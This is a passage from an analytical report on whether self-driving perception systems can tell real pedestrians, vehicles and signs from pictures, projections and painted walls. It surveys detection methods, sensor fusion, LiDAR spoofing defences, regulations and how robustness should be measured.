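| EyeDAS, trained on animals and vehicles, tested on humans | 1.6% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
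| EyeDAS, trained on humans and vehicles, tested on animals | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| EyeDAS, trained on humans, tested on vehicles and animals | 0% | 28.5% | 24.9% |

The first three rows give results for standard image classifiers that the researchers retrained to tell pictures from real objects in a single frame. They did badly, but that doesn't show that one frame contains too little evidence. Each classifier was trained on 170 of the same 220 examples, with the other 50 held back for validation, and 170 is very few for a large network. Cropping closely around the object also removes much of what makes a billboard obvious to a person, such as its frame and lettering.

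### New cities and new objects

EyeDAS transferred well between cities. The researchers trained it on two cities at a time and tested it on others, for 15 combinations. With no real objects rejected, it accepted no pictures as real in 13 of the combinations. In the other two, both tested on New York, it accepted 15.4% and 7.7% of the pictures, which would be two and one out of 13 pictures.

The results across object types are worse. After training only on humans, EyeDAS rejected 28.5% of real vehicles and animals at the default threshold, and accepted 24.9% of pictured ones at another threshold. Changing the object type raised the picture acceptance rate tenfold, so it is hard to accept Levy and colleagues' conclusion from the same experiment that the method does not depend on the type of object. One plausible cause is that people swing their arms and legs, so a classifier trained only on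 people is tuned to more change than a rigid car produces.

A developer could reduce this problem by training the check on every class the detector recognises. But roads also contain objects outside those classes, and the check would be least reliable for them.

### Change is a substitute for depth

EyeDAS's four measures capture changes that usually accompany depth, but none of them measures distance, and even in ordinary situations the changes don't always match the depth. A parked car close to a plain wall may change very little over 200 milliseconds. A video billboard showing somebody walking changes a great deal, although the screen is flat. The check could therefore reject the car and accept the person on the screen.

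Levy and colleagues acknowledge the first case. They say EyeDAS may perform poorly when a real object and its background are both stationary, although errors should become much less common if the car is moving or the camera is refocusing. If the car is stationary too, they see no danger to its passengers. This overlooks a car that is about to move. If somebody is standing still in front of it, the software has to recognise that person as real before the car pulls away.

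The blur measure is the strongest of the four. Used alone at the default threshold, it accepted no pictures and kept 95.0% of real objects, while each of the other three kept 62% or less. Levy and colleagues attribute its success to autofocus, but at road distances a small lens produces almost no difference in blur. Moving limbs and a shifting background would also change a blur map. If they are the cause, the measure depends on motion even more than the researchers suggest.

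The EyeDAS paper also acknowledges low light as a weakness, although it expects roads suitable for autonomous cars to have adequate lighting. Projected phantoms work best in the evening and at night, so EyeDAS may be weakest against the attack that GhostBusters was built to detect. Using both checks together might help, but it could also reject more real objects. If one check rejected 1% of real objects and the other rejected a different 1%, a system that acted on either rejection would reject 2%.

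EyeDAS takes about 220 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough to be useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres in that time. Once GhostBusters has the two frames, it takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics processor.

### Lessons from photographs of faces

Face recognition systems have a similar problem, because someone may try to unlock a phone by holding up a photograph of its owner. Specialists call this a presentation attack, and the software that looks for it presentation attack detection. Many of the older methods look for signs of life such as blinking or a pulse. Levy and colleagues rejected these methods for use in cars because they do not work on vehicles and may not work on a person photographed from behind.

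A more general approach is to look for traces left by the picture itself. *Noise Modeling, Synthesis and Classification for Generic Object Anti-Spoofing* (Stehouwer, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to everyday objects. The researchers had in mind online shopping, where a seller might photograph a picture of an item instead of the item itself. Every camera adds its own faint pattern to an image, which the researchers call sensor noise. A screen adds another, which they call medium noise, such as the moiré ripples that appear when the screen's grid of pixels interferes with the camera's.

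The GOSet dataset has 2,849 videos of 24 objects, including shoes, keys and a stapler, filmed with seven cameras. Of its seven listed media, six are screens and the other, "live", means no medium at all, so the dataset includes no printed pictures. The main network, GOLab, identifies the camera and the medium from small patches of each frame, and its predictions for all the patches determine the result for the video.

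GOLab identified the camera in 87.6% of videos but the medium in only 43.2%. It often confused one screen with another, which doesn't matter for detecting whether there is a screen. Its half total error rate, the average of the picture acceptance rate and the real-object rejection rate, was 6.3%. The best earlier method the team tried on the same data had a rate of 13.4%, and guessing would give about 50%.

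Some of GOLab's errors came from the cameras and the surroundings. Images from the iPod, the lowest-quality camera, tended to look like images of a screen, while those from the highest-quality camera tended to look like images of real objects. Patterned carpet made real objects look fake, while smooth, reflective surfaces made fake ones look real.

Noise is also hard to use with new equipment. Stehouwer and colleagues trained a small network on GOSet and tested it on two collections of faces. Its half total error rate was 9.5% on the first and 33.4% on the second, and they attribute the poor result to unfamiliar cameras and media. An existing face method trained on the first collection had an error rate of 37.0% on GOSet. To reduce the need for new recordings, the team trained another network to add the noise of a chosen camera and screen to live images. When GOLab was trained on half of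 the live videos and a third of the matching screen videos, adding these synthetic images lowered its error rate from 19.6% to 14.9%.

Distance is a further obstacle for a car. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 0.4 millimetres of a photograph held 40 centimetres away, but 3 centimetres of a poster 30 metres away. At that distance, print dots and the pixels of a small screen would blend together in the image. A large outdoor screen has a coarser grid, so it might still leave some trace.

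For the face tests, Stehouwer and colleagues used GOSet to train a smaller version of a network that Yaojie Liu, Amin Jourabloo and Xiaoming Liu described in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2018). The 2018 network learns to output a depth map rather than a single answer for each image. For a live face, the correct map has the shape of a face, with the nose nearer than the ears, and for a photograph it is flat. Learning the correct depth at every point of the image gives the network less opportunity to rely on one accidental detail.

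However, the network estimates the depth map from a single image instead of measuring depth, so it has to recognise a photograph from its appearance and then output a flat map. This works for faces partly because all faces have roughly the same shape. The version for GOSet doesn't use depth and instead marks each pixel as live or fake, perhaps because objects such as staplers and shoes have no shape in common.

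### Newer face checks

Earlier methods relied on noise patterns and flat depth maps. Many recent ones take a large network already trained on a wide range of images and adapt it to faces. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They train a small number of additional weights, partly by having the network predict its own internal description of hidden parts of a face.

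To test this on unfamiliar attacks, Yusuf and colleagues trained the network on a face dataset called SiW-Mv2, leaving out one category of attack at a time. The average half total error rate was 3.36%, which is low for attacks the network had not learned from. A new camera is a different challenge from a new kind of attack. The researchers also trained on some datasets and tested on others, where the people, cameras and pictures can all change at once. They report that their method can improve performance there, but the gain varies with the training data and the test, so changes in equipment evidently still matter six years after GOSet.

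*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing Using Only Real Face Images* (2025) describes a method that trains only on real faces and learns a range of text-like descriptions of possible fakes. It lowered the error for silicone masks from 17.82% to 4.79%. Training without fakes is encouraging for roads, since nobody can collect every future poster in advance. However, a silicone mask is a solid object, so this result does not concern pictures.

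Even a very good face check might be unsuitable for a car, because the more serious error there is rejecting a real person. On a phone, the more serious error is accepting a photograph, since an owner who is rejected can try again. A half total error rate of 3.36% could mean that the system rejects about one in 30 real people, which would be disastrous in traffic, though acceptable on a phone.

### Can vision-language models make the judgement?

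A developer could ask a vision-language model whether a person in an image is real or part of an advertisement. Such models learn from a wide variety of images and text, which should help them recognise a billboard or a bus. Yao and colleagues used one in their depth method but asked it only about glass and mirrors.

Ju, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the judgement more directly in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models' Ability to Distinguish Between Objects*. They photographed real people indoors alongside mannequins and banners showing people, and asked a range of models what was there. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly distinguished the three in 17 of 18 images (94.44%) on the first version of the question. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to nearly 100%. The images also mixed mannequins with banners, so the score isn't a picture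 acceptance rate.

The same team used 82 images of everyday objects and solid replicas, such as toy fruit. GPT-4o named the object correctly in 98.59% of cases on one question, but its accuracy at telling real from fake fell almost to zero on another. Accuracy generally rose when the question gave more information about the answer the researchers wanted. A model may therefore call a plastic apple an apple unless the question mentions that it could be fake. A driving system's prompt could always mention this, so the low scores may understate what such a model could do on the road. Vision-language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so current ones may do better.

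*InstructFLIP* (2025) introduces a vision-language model trained to tell real faces from fake ones, and compares it with two general models on example images. InstructBLIP often called fake faces real, while GPT-4o declined to give a verdict and suggested using specialised software. Since GPT-4o did answer Ju and colleagues' questions about people and banners, its refusal may reflect how its developers want it to handle faces or how the question was worded, rather than an inability to tell the difference.

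*From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) describes a model that can use other software before it answers. One tool enlarges part of the image, and another brings out fine texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. In one published example, the model detects a hand holding up a face, infers that the face is probably a paper cut-out, and enlarges its edges to check for signs of printing.

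A model that writes out its reasoning and uses tools would probably take much longer than EyeDAS's 220 milliseconds, so it would be a poor choice for deciding whether to brake. It could be more useful during development. A developer could use it to find posters and billboards in training images, have people check the results, and train a faster detector on the corrected labels.

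## Does a second kind of sensor settle the matter?

A car with LiDAR can measure whether a surface is flat instead of judging from its appearance. The measurement reveals a wall painted like a road and, at moderate distances, a cardboard pedestrian. But it helps only if the software responds well when the camera and the LiDAR disagree. For example, a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports a person will still brake for nearly every convincing poster.

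### What each sensor measures

A LiDAR records each returning laser pulse as a point with a position in space and a reflection strength, as Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exorcising "Wraith"*. A radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching, but it has trouble telling apart objects that lie in nearly the same direction. Ultrasonic sensors, the small discs in a car's bumpers, time echoes of sound and work only over a few metres.

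| | LiDAR | Radar | Ultrasonic, within a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person projected onto the road | Ordinary road | Nothing unusual | Nothing |
| Poster of a person on a wall | A flat wall with no figure | The wall, but no figure | The wall |
| Cardboard cut-out in the road | A flat patch shaped like a person | A weak reflection or none | An obstacle |
| Wall painted like a road | An upright surface across the road | A strong reflection from brick, very little from foam | An obstacle |

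Only the LiDAR can show that a figure is flat. Its distances are typically wrong by a few centimetres, and the error grows little with range, whereas the example stereo cameras were wrong by 30 centimetres at 30 metres. But the LiDAR needs enough points on the figure, and their number falls with distance. If it takes a measurement every 0.1 degrees across and every 0.2 degrees down, a person 30 metres away returns about 160 points, which is plenty to tell a rounded body from a board. At 100 metres the same person returns about 15, enough to show that something is standing there but probably not the shape of its surface.

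Newer LiDAR units have finer vertical resolution. Huawei says its latest unit, which has 896 scan lines, can reliably identify a carton 14 centimetres high at 120 metres, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The claim is plausible. If the lines cover 25 degrees vertically, they are 6 centimetres apart at that distance, so about two would cross the carton. With 128 lines over the same angle, the gaps would be 41 centimetres and the unit could miss the carton.

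Radar resolves far less detail than LiDAR. An antenna 10 centimetres wide, working at the 77 GHz common in cars, can separate objects only if they are about 2 degrees apart, which at a distance of 30 metres is 1.2 metres, wider than a person. Radar software also tends to discount reflections from stationary objects, because bridges, signs and drain covers produce so many. Even a strong reflection from a painted wall may therefore not make the car brake. Mark Rober's wall was polystyrene foam, which radio waves pass through almost freely, so a Tesla with radar might well have driven through it too, though the Lexus with LiDAR stopped.

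Ultrasonic sensors detect almost any solid surface, but too late to stop a car at ordinary driving speeds. With a sensor range of 5 metres, a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 20 km/h or less.

LiDAR may also help with road signs and lane markings, which are flat whether genuine or not. Genuine signs usually have a reflective sheet that sends light back towards its source, and road paint often contains glass beads that do the same. Paper and projected light don't have this effect, so a weak laser reflection from an apparent stop sign would be a reason to doubt it. Dirt and wear also weaken the reflection from real signs, so dismissing a sign on this evidence alone would be risky.

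### Either sensor, or both?

The simplest ways to combine two sensors are to act when either one reports an object, or only when both do. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the camera software mistakes 90% of pictures for real objects and misses 1% of real objects. The LiDAR software mistakes 5% of pictures for real objects and misses 2% of real objects. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one sensor makes a mistake by the other no more likely.

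If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system ignores a picture only when both sensors reject it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. It misses a real object only when both sensors miss it, which happens in 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, of cases. If both sensors must agree, the system accepts 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of pictures and detects 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of real objects.

| Rule | Pictures accepted | Real objects missed |
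|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 1% |
| LiDAR alone | 5% | 2% |
| Either is enough | 90.5% | 0.02% |
| Both must agree | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Under the "either" rule, adding a LiDAR to the camera makes the car slightly more likely to mistake a picture for a real object, but the car misses only a fiftieth as many real objects.

The choice depends on how common pictures are and how bad each error is. If 5% of objects are pictures, as in Levy and colleagues' collection, then out of 100,000 objects the "either" rule would accept 4,525 pictures and miss 19 real objects. Requiring agreement would cut the accepted pictures to 225 but raise the missed real objects to 2,831. The stricter rule removes about 4,300 false alarms but misses about 2,800 more people, animals and vehicles, so it is better only if missing a real object is less than about one and a half times as bad as reacting to a picture.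 Nobody designing a car would accept that ratio.

It is optimistic to assume that the two sensors' misses are independent, because a person who is far away, half hidden or behind heavy rain is hard for both to detect. If the LiDAR missed 30% of the real objects that the camera missed, instead of 2%, the "either" rule would miss 0.3% of real objects. That is 15 times the figure in the table, but still less than a third of the camera's miss rate.

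### Why a car might brake despite its radar

Nassi et al. and Levy et al. think Teslas with radar braked for pictures because they used essentially the "either" rule. Whether or not they are right about Tesla, the example shows why engineers might choose such a rule.

Among the same 100,000 objects, the camera would report an object and the LiDAR would not for 4,275 pictures and 1,881 real objects, so 31% of them would be real. Braking is sensible at those odds, even though the LiDAR would be right in most of these cases.

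The case for braking is even stronger with a weaker sensor. If a radar missed 40% of real objects, 90% of the objects that the camera reported and the radar did not would be real. The radar's failure to detect an object would then be almost no evidence that the object was a picture.

Levy and colleagues use the policy to explain why combining sensors does not solve the problem and why a camera-only check is needed. They are partly right, since some products, such as the Mobileye 630 PRO, have only one camera. But a check like EyeDAS must also be able to overrule the detector, so that the car acts on an object only when both accept it. A carmaker willing to let EyeDAS overrule the detector could let a LiDAR do so too, so the policy is no reason to prefer a second program to a second sensor.

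### Measuring that a space is empty

Much of the difficulty comes from treating the LiDAR as a second detector that outputs "person" or "no person". Its points contain more useful evidence. A LiDAR program can fail to recognise a person whose body has returned dozens of points, but if pulses travel through the place where the person should be and hit something behind it, that is evidence that nobody is there.

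If someone projects an image of a child onto the road, lidar pulses aimed at the head will hit the road well beyond the feet, whereas a real child would block them. A pulse that never returns is weaker evidence that the space is empty, because dark clothing can absorb it and glass can deflect it.

With this evidence, the software can respond differently to each combination of camera and LiDAR results.

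| Camera software reports | LiDAR measures | Likely causes | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the path | A surface at that distance | A person or a cut-out | Stop |
| Person in the path | Road visible through the figure | A projection | Slow down, measure again, then continue |
| Person in the path | Too few points to decide | A distant or dark-clothed person, or a picture | Slow down and treat as a person |
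| Person | A flat wall clear of the path | A poster | Drive on |
| Open road | A surface across the path | A painted wall or an unfamiliar obstacle | Stop |

Neither the painted wall nor the cut-out needs any judgement about pictures, because the car should stop for both. (In practice the software also has to rule out spray and exhaust fumes, which return laser light without being solid.)

Slowing down is a useful compromise in uncertain cases. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h cuts its braking distance from 14 metres to 5 and gains time for more measurements. But slowing can still annoy or endanger the driver behind, so a car that did this at every bus advertisement would be unacceptable.

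### What learned fusion does with a disagreement

Many newer systems combine sensors through learned fusion rather than a written rule. A network receives camera and LiDAR data together, and training determines how much weight each gets. This can work better than a fixed vote because the network can learn to rely on LiDAR for distance and on the camera for reading signs, or to give the camera less weight at night.

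Pictures of objects are as rare in this training data as in any other, so a network would have a low loss even if it classified objects by appearance and used LiDAR only to place the box. Some developers also blank out one sensor at random during training. This helps the network keep working if a sensor fails, but it also trains the network to accept an object on camera evidence alone, much as the "either" rule does.

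A network can also receive LiDAR points from a wall and still drive into it, as TransFuser++ did in Fail2Drive. A separate program that brakes for any measured surface in the path would not depend on training examples of blocked roads, although it would need careful tuning to avoid stopping for steam or a plastic bag.

### False distances

LiDAR can also produce false alarms. An attacker with suitable equipment can send laser light back to the sensor so that it records points where nothing exists, and the detector may then report a car. Other attacks use a specially shaped object. Xiao and colleagues describe how a forged car could cause harm by making the victim brake suddenly on a motorway or stay stopped at a traffic light after it turns green.

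The forged cars in the study had two common weaknesses. Their parts often did not resemble those of a real car when examined closely, and they had too few points for their apparent distance. With the LiDAR assumed earlier, the back of a real car should return more than 4,000 points at 10 metres and about 280 at 40 metres, because the count falls with the square of the distance. A forged car has to appear close to make the victim's car brake, but the attacker's equipment cannot add as many points as a real car would return at that distance.

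A fixed minimum number of points would wrongly reject some real cars that are close but mostly hidden behind others, so Xiao and colleagues trained a small network to judge each case in context. It divides the scene into narrow vertical columns and estimates, from the points in each column and their distances, whether the column belongs to a real object. The method keeps a detected box only if most of the columns inside it are judged real. In most of their tests, it removed at least 70% of forged cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%.

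Adding a second kind of sensor does not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues report that their defence also worked when added to fusion models, which implies that those models had still detected some forged cars as real. The remaining weakness depends on how the system combines the sensors. If either sensor alone can make the car brake, an attacker needs to fool only one, using a projector for the camera or false points for the LiDAR. If both must detect an object before the car brakes, false alarms are harder to cause, but an attacker can hide a real object by defeating one sensor.

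Xiao and colleagues are less concerned than Levy and colleagues about rejecting real objects, because objects far from the car have little effect on its next move and the tracking software that runs after the detector tolerates brief errors. In a common design running at 30 frames per second, the tracker starts tracking a new object after it is detected in 6 consecutive frames but drops an existing one only after 60 frames, or two seconds, without a match.

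That works well against scattered errors. It helps less if the check rejects the same person in every frame, perhaps because only a head and shoulders show above a parked car. The system also has no earlier track for someone who has just stepped into the road.

### What the companies argue

According to News18a, Tesla defends using cameras alone by arguing that extra sensors reduce reliability and raise costs. An opinion article in the New Jersey Globe also supports Tesla's approach, calling its cars the most accessible option and comparing their use of cameras with the way a person drives. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, has also moved entirely to cameras and has repeatedly denied rumours that it will return to LiDAR, according to Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar*.

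Huawei, which supplies driving systems to many Chinese brands, takes the opposite view. At a conference on 23 April 2026, it reaffirmed its commitment to combining cameras, LiDAR and radar (Huanqiu, 2026). The Huanqiu article argues that no single sensor is good enough once responsibility shifts from the driver to the system. Huawei says that cars using its assisted driving travelled 4.2 times as far between serious collisions as cars driven by the average Chinese driver. This figure is little evidence about the sensors, because a human was supervising, drivers may switch the system on mostly where driving is easy, and there was no similar fleet without LiDAR for comparison.

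The argument about reliability is a serious one, because sensors do disagree and the right response is not always obvious. But removing the LiDAR would only hide the disagreement. In the example, the camera would still accept 90% of pictures as objects, and the software would have lost its best means of identifying them. A system can in principle ignore a measurement it does not trust, so an extra sensor need not make its decisions worse, but in practice each one adds calibration, computing and more ways to break down. Cost is the stronger objection for a mass-market car, particularly since an engineer could spend the money on reducing any of many other errors.

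### Does any law require a second sensor?

Several accounts in 2026 claimed that governments had settled the question. Huxiu's *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (roughly "Tesla trapped in pure vision", 2026) says that a New Jersey bill requires radar at Level 3 and LiDAR at Level 4, which the bill's text does not support. (A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its permitted conditions.) The article also says that China's new rules forbid a Level 3 system to rely on one type of signal, but reviews of the published draft contradict this.

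The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot programme for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, so it has no rule for Level 3. The bill requires a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles. It names neither LiDAR nor radar, although those are the obvious choices. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* describes the effect on Tesla and quotes the sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, denying that the bill targets the company. The bill is not yet law. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists its referral to the Senate's budget committee on 11 May 2026 as the last action.

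When a camera sees a picture of an object, the purpose of the clause matters more than the number of sensors. The additional sensors must be able to detect obstacles "in the event of failure of the camera system", so that the car can stop safely. A camera that records a sharp image of a poster has not failed in the ordinary sense. A car whose software uses the other sensors only when the camera breaks could meet the requirement and still brake for the poster or drive at a painted wall.

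China's standard is further along. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models, lists the standard as GB 44721-2026, issued on 30 July. It becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027 for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but does not cover automated parking, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) confirms.

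The rumour about sensors began with a video posted on 19 June, while the draft was open for comment. Yu Tao, a vice president of XPENG, replied that the draft did not mention LiDAR. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gasgoo reviewed the text and found no requirement for any particular sensor, and Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (2026) reached the same conclusion. The draft did require backup for steering, braking, power and control, which may have caused the confusion. For sensing, it set only performance targets, such as coverage 9 metres to either side and a forward range that increases with speed.

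Both reviews cover the June draft, and the final text could differ. Counterpoint Research's *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving* (2026), published after the standard was issued, finds that the standard's requirements for fault tolerance and detection range favor multiple sensors. This is compatible with the reviews, since a standard can set targets that are hard to meet with cameras alone and still not specify how to meet them.

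Neither the bill nor the standard covers driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which produced most of the incidents with pictures. For the vehicles it does cover, China's general requirement may matter more than any list of sensors. Global China EV reports that a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and attentive driver", and such a driver does not brake for a face on a bus or steer into a painted wall. A manufacturer must support its safety claims with evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, but that evidence will cover pictures only if the tests include them.

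## How should robustness to pictures be measured?

The usual score for a detector barely changes if the detector mistakes every picture in the test set for a real object, so developers need to test for this error specifically. A good test would need many more real objects than pictures, because mistaking a real person for a picture is the worse error and matters even at a very low rate. Official vehicle tests are little help so far. Neither of the US braking rule's two false-alarm tests uses a picture, and its pedestrian tests require a car to brake for an imitation person.

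### Why average precision hides the problem

Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a human label, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but produces more false alarms. Average precision is precision averaged over every level of recall, so a detector scores 100% if it finds every labelled object with higher confidence than any of its false alarms.

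Suppose a test set contains 995 real people and five people on posters. One detector finds all 1,000 figures, gives the posters much the same scores as the people, and makes no other mistakes. Another finds the 995 people, ignores the posters, and makes no mistakes.

| Annotators' treatment of the posters | Average precision, detector that accepts them | Average precision, detector that ignores them |
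|---|---|---|
| Labelled as background | 99.5% | 100% |
| Masked | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled "person" | 100% | 99.5% |

The two detectors treat posters in opposite ways, yet their scores differ by half a point at most. If the annotators boxed the posters as people, the worse detector, which also reports them as people, scores higher. Real detectors also make many other errors, so a developer could offset the half point by improving the detector to find a few more half-hidden pedestrians.

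The picture acceptance rate would be 100% for the first detector and 0% for the second. Developers could already calculate it on Open Images, whose labels mark depictions, although a drawing of a cat is a poor test of how a detector handles a life-size photograph of a pedestrian.

### Matched scenes on a test track

A better test would compare a real object with its picture and change as little else as possible. Fail2Drive takes this approach with paired routes in a simulator, but it has no blank wall to compare with the painted one. On a test track, a team could mark one spot and test four conditions there: a person, a life-size photograph of that person on a board, a blank board of the same size, and nothing. The life-size print would appear as large as the person from every distance, so the software could not tell them apart by size. The team could then add enlarged figures, which are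 more typical of billboards.

The blank board shows whether the car reacts to the picture or to the object carrying it. This is still unknown for the bus in Sydney.

| At the marked spot | Right response beside the road | Right response in the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Drive on with care | Stop |
| Photograph on a board | Drive on | Stop |
| Blank board | Drive on | Stop |
| Nothing | Drive on | Drive on |

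A car should stop for either a person or a photograph of a person in its path, so the team can't tell from braking alone whether the software mistook the photograph for a person. They also need to record how the software classified it. When the photograph is beside the road, the team can use braking to measure the picture's effect. If a car brakes on 12% of approaches to the photograph and 2% of approaches to the blank board, the picture accounts for about 10 percentage points of the braking rate.

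For classification, the team could count a pair as a success only if the system accepts the person and rejects the picture. A system that accepts everything or rejects everything would then score zero. The team should still report the two error rates separately, because rejecting a person and accepting a picture have very different consequences.

The pictures should include matt and glossy prints, screens and projections, because each defeats different checks. A screen can show a walking person, and a projection has no board to detect. Distance matters as much, because the example stereo cameras could identify a cardboard figure at up to about 17 metres but not at 40. One approach from 80 metres to 10 covers the whole range, and the team can report error rates at several points along it. Approaches from different angles would show whether a check works only when the picture faces the camera.

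Face recognition researchers have made recordings of this kind for years. *Replay-Mobile*, a collection from the Swiss research institute Idiap, has 640 clips of attacks on 40 people and 550 clips of genuine users. The attacks use printed photographs and a matt screen, and the attacker held the recording device by hand for some of the prints. The genuine clips cover five kinds of lighting.

Idiap divides the attacks into training, development and test sets, so a developer can choose a threshold on the development set and then measure both error rates once on the test set. The published tests of EyeDAS and GhostBusters used the test data to choose the threshold, which a separate development set would avoid. A version for road scenes should also keep some object types, places and kinds of picture out of training, because EyeDAS accepted about three to ten times as many pictures when tested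 on unfamiliar types of object.

When measuring braking, the team should record the hardest deceleration, the speed lost and how long the braking lasted, plus the speed at impact if the car hits something. A simple count of braking events would treat losing 5 km/h for a poster, which is a nuisance, the same as stopping in a motorway lane, which could cause a crash.

### How much 42 pictures can show

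If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no errors in n tests falls to 5% when the true error rate is about 3/n. So after 300 tests without an error, a developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

EyeDAS's published acceptance rate of 2.4% probably means that it accepted one picture out of 42. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.1% to 13%. A check that accepts one picture in eight on average would accept no more than one of the 42 about once in 40 such tests. At the default setting, EyeDAS accepted none of the pictures, but its true acceptance rate there could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

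The figure of 42 pictures is inferred from the rates that Levy and colleagues give for the seven detectors. Two values in their comparison of EyeDAS's component programs, 3.3% and 10.0%, would fit 30 pictures better. Printing the number of errors beside each percentage would remove the doubt.

The sample of real objects is larger. If 42 of the 1,780 test objects were pictures, 1,738 were real. None of these was rejected, so the true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.17%. The choice of threshold guaranteed this result, but 0.17% is still a reasonable upper limit if the threshold lies exactly at the lowest score among 1,738 independent real objects, because the next real object then has about one chance in 1,739 of scoring lower. This assumes that the next object comes from similar streets, which seven dash-cam videos can't guarantee.

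| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

These numbers refer to independent tests, and 20 frames of one poster count as little more than one.

A test track could handle enough trials with pictures. Testing four kinds of picture 300 times each takes 1,200 approaches, or about 100 hours at five minutes per approach. Real objects would need many more trials, because a carmaker would want the check to reject far fewer than 1% of them. The carmaker could run the check in ordinary cars without letting it affect the driving, and have people review every object it would have rejected. They would not need to review the objects it kept, so testing even 300,000 real objects might be practical.

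### A day of detections

To see why such low rates matter, suppose a car detects 10,000 separate objects in a day. About 5% of the objects in Levy and colleagues' collection were pictures, and they say the collection reflects what cars encounter. That may be true of the city streets in their videos, but a suburb with few billboards might have a tenth as many pictures.

The table applies two settings of EyeDAS to both cases. The default setting rejected 3.2% of real objects and accepted no pictures. The other setting accepted 2.4% of pictures, and for it the table uses a 0.17% rejection rate of real objects, which the test could not rule out.

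| In one day | 5% of objects are pictures | 0.5% of objects are pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Default: real objects dismissed | 304 | 318 |
| Default: pictures dismissed | 500 | 50 |
| Default: real objects, as a share of all dismissals | 38% | 86% |
| Other setting: real objects dismissed | 16 | 17 |
| Other setting: pictures dismissed | 488 | 49 |
| Other setting: real objects, as a share of all dismissals | 3% | 26% |

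At the default setting in the suburb, the check correctly dismisses every picture, but six of every seven objects it dismisses are real. The check performs no worse there than elsewhere, but real objects outnumber pictures by 199 to one, so dismissing even a small share of them produces many errors.

Most of the 16 real objects dismissed at the other setting would be parked cars or people on the pavement, which the car could ignore for a moment without harm. But if one real object in 1,000 required the car to brake, a fleet of 100,000 cars would dismiss about 1,600 such objects a day. Most pictures accepted as real are harmless too, since a car shouldn't brake for a person on the pavement, real or printed. The number of wrong braking decisions therefore matters more than the number of wrong labels, and neither can be calculated from the other.

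### What road tests could borrow from biometrics

Testers of face and fingerprint systems already have a standard for reporting both errors. In ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO (2023) defines the attack presentation classification error rate as the proportion of attacks that a check wrongly classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the proportion of genuine presentations that it wrongly classifies as attacks. For a road test, these would be the picture acceptance rate and the real-object rejection rate. (ISO's "false positive" is a genuine presentation flagged as an attack, the reverse of Levy and colleagues' usage.)

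The standard's most useful feature for roads is that testers calculate the attack rate separately for each "species", a group of fakes made in the same way. ISO illustrates why with an example of two systems tested on ten species. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can succeed every time. If attackers could not use that species, the first system would be better.

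On roads, pictures can fool a car through deliberate deception or by accident. A car that rejects every print and screen but accepts every projection would be easy to deceive with a projector, but it would do well against ordinary advertising, which rarely projects pedestrians onto roads. For deliberate deception, the relevant result is the worst rate among the kinds of picture an attacker could afford to make, which is close to another of ISO's measures. For accidental errors, it is the average rate, weighted by how often each kind appears beside roads. Readers can calculate either result if a team publishes the rate for each kind of picture.

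ISO also has a separate rate for attacks that produce no response. A detector that never draws a box around a poster has not recognised it as a picture, and may be bad at finding people too. Counting that poster as correctly rejected could make a poor detector appear robust. No response is the dangerous outcome when the picture is a painted wall.

One measure in the standard would transfer badly to cars because it adds the rate at which impostors get through to the rate at which the system rejects genuine users. A total of 5% could mean that a car accepts one picture in 20 as real or that it ignores one person in 20, and the second fault would be far more dangerous.

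The standard warns that different laboratories may not reproduce an error rate, that a more skilled tester may find a higher one, and that rates for known materials do not carry over to new ones. It adds that stored recordings often cannot replace physical tests, because many systems have additional sensors, and that slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier results useless. Both problems apply to cars, since a video of a poster cannot test a LiDAR and carmakers regularly update driving software. A laboratory would therefore have to keep its boards and repeat the test.

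### Do official vehicle tests include pictures?

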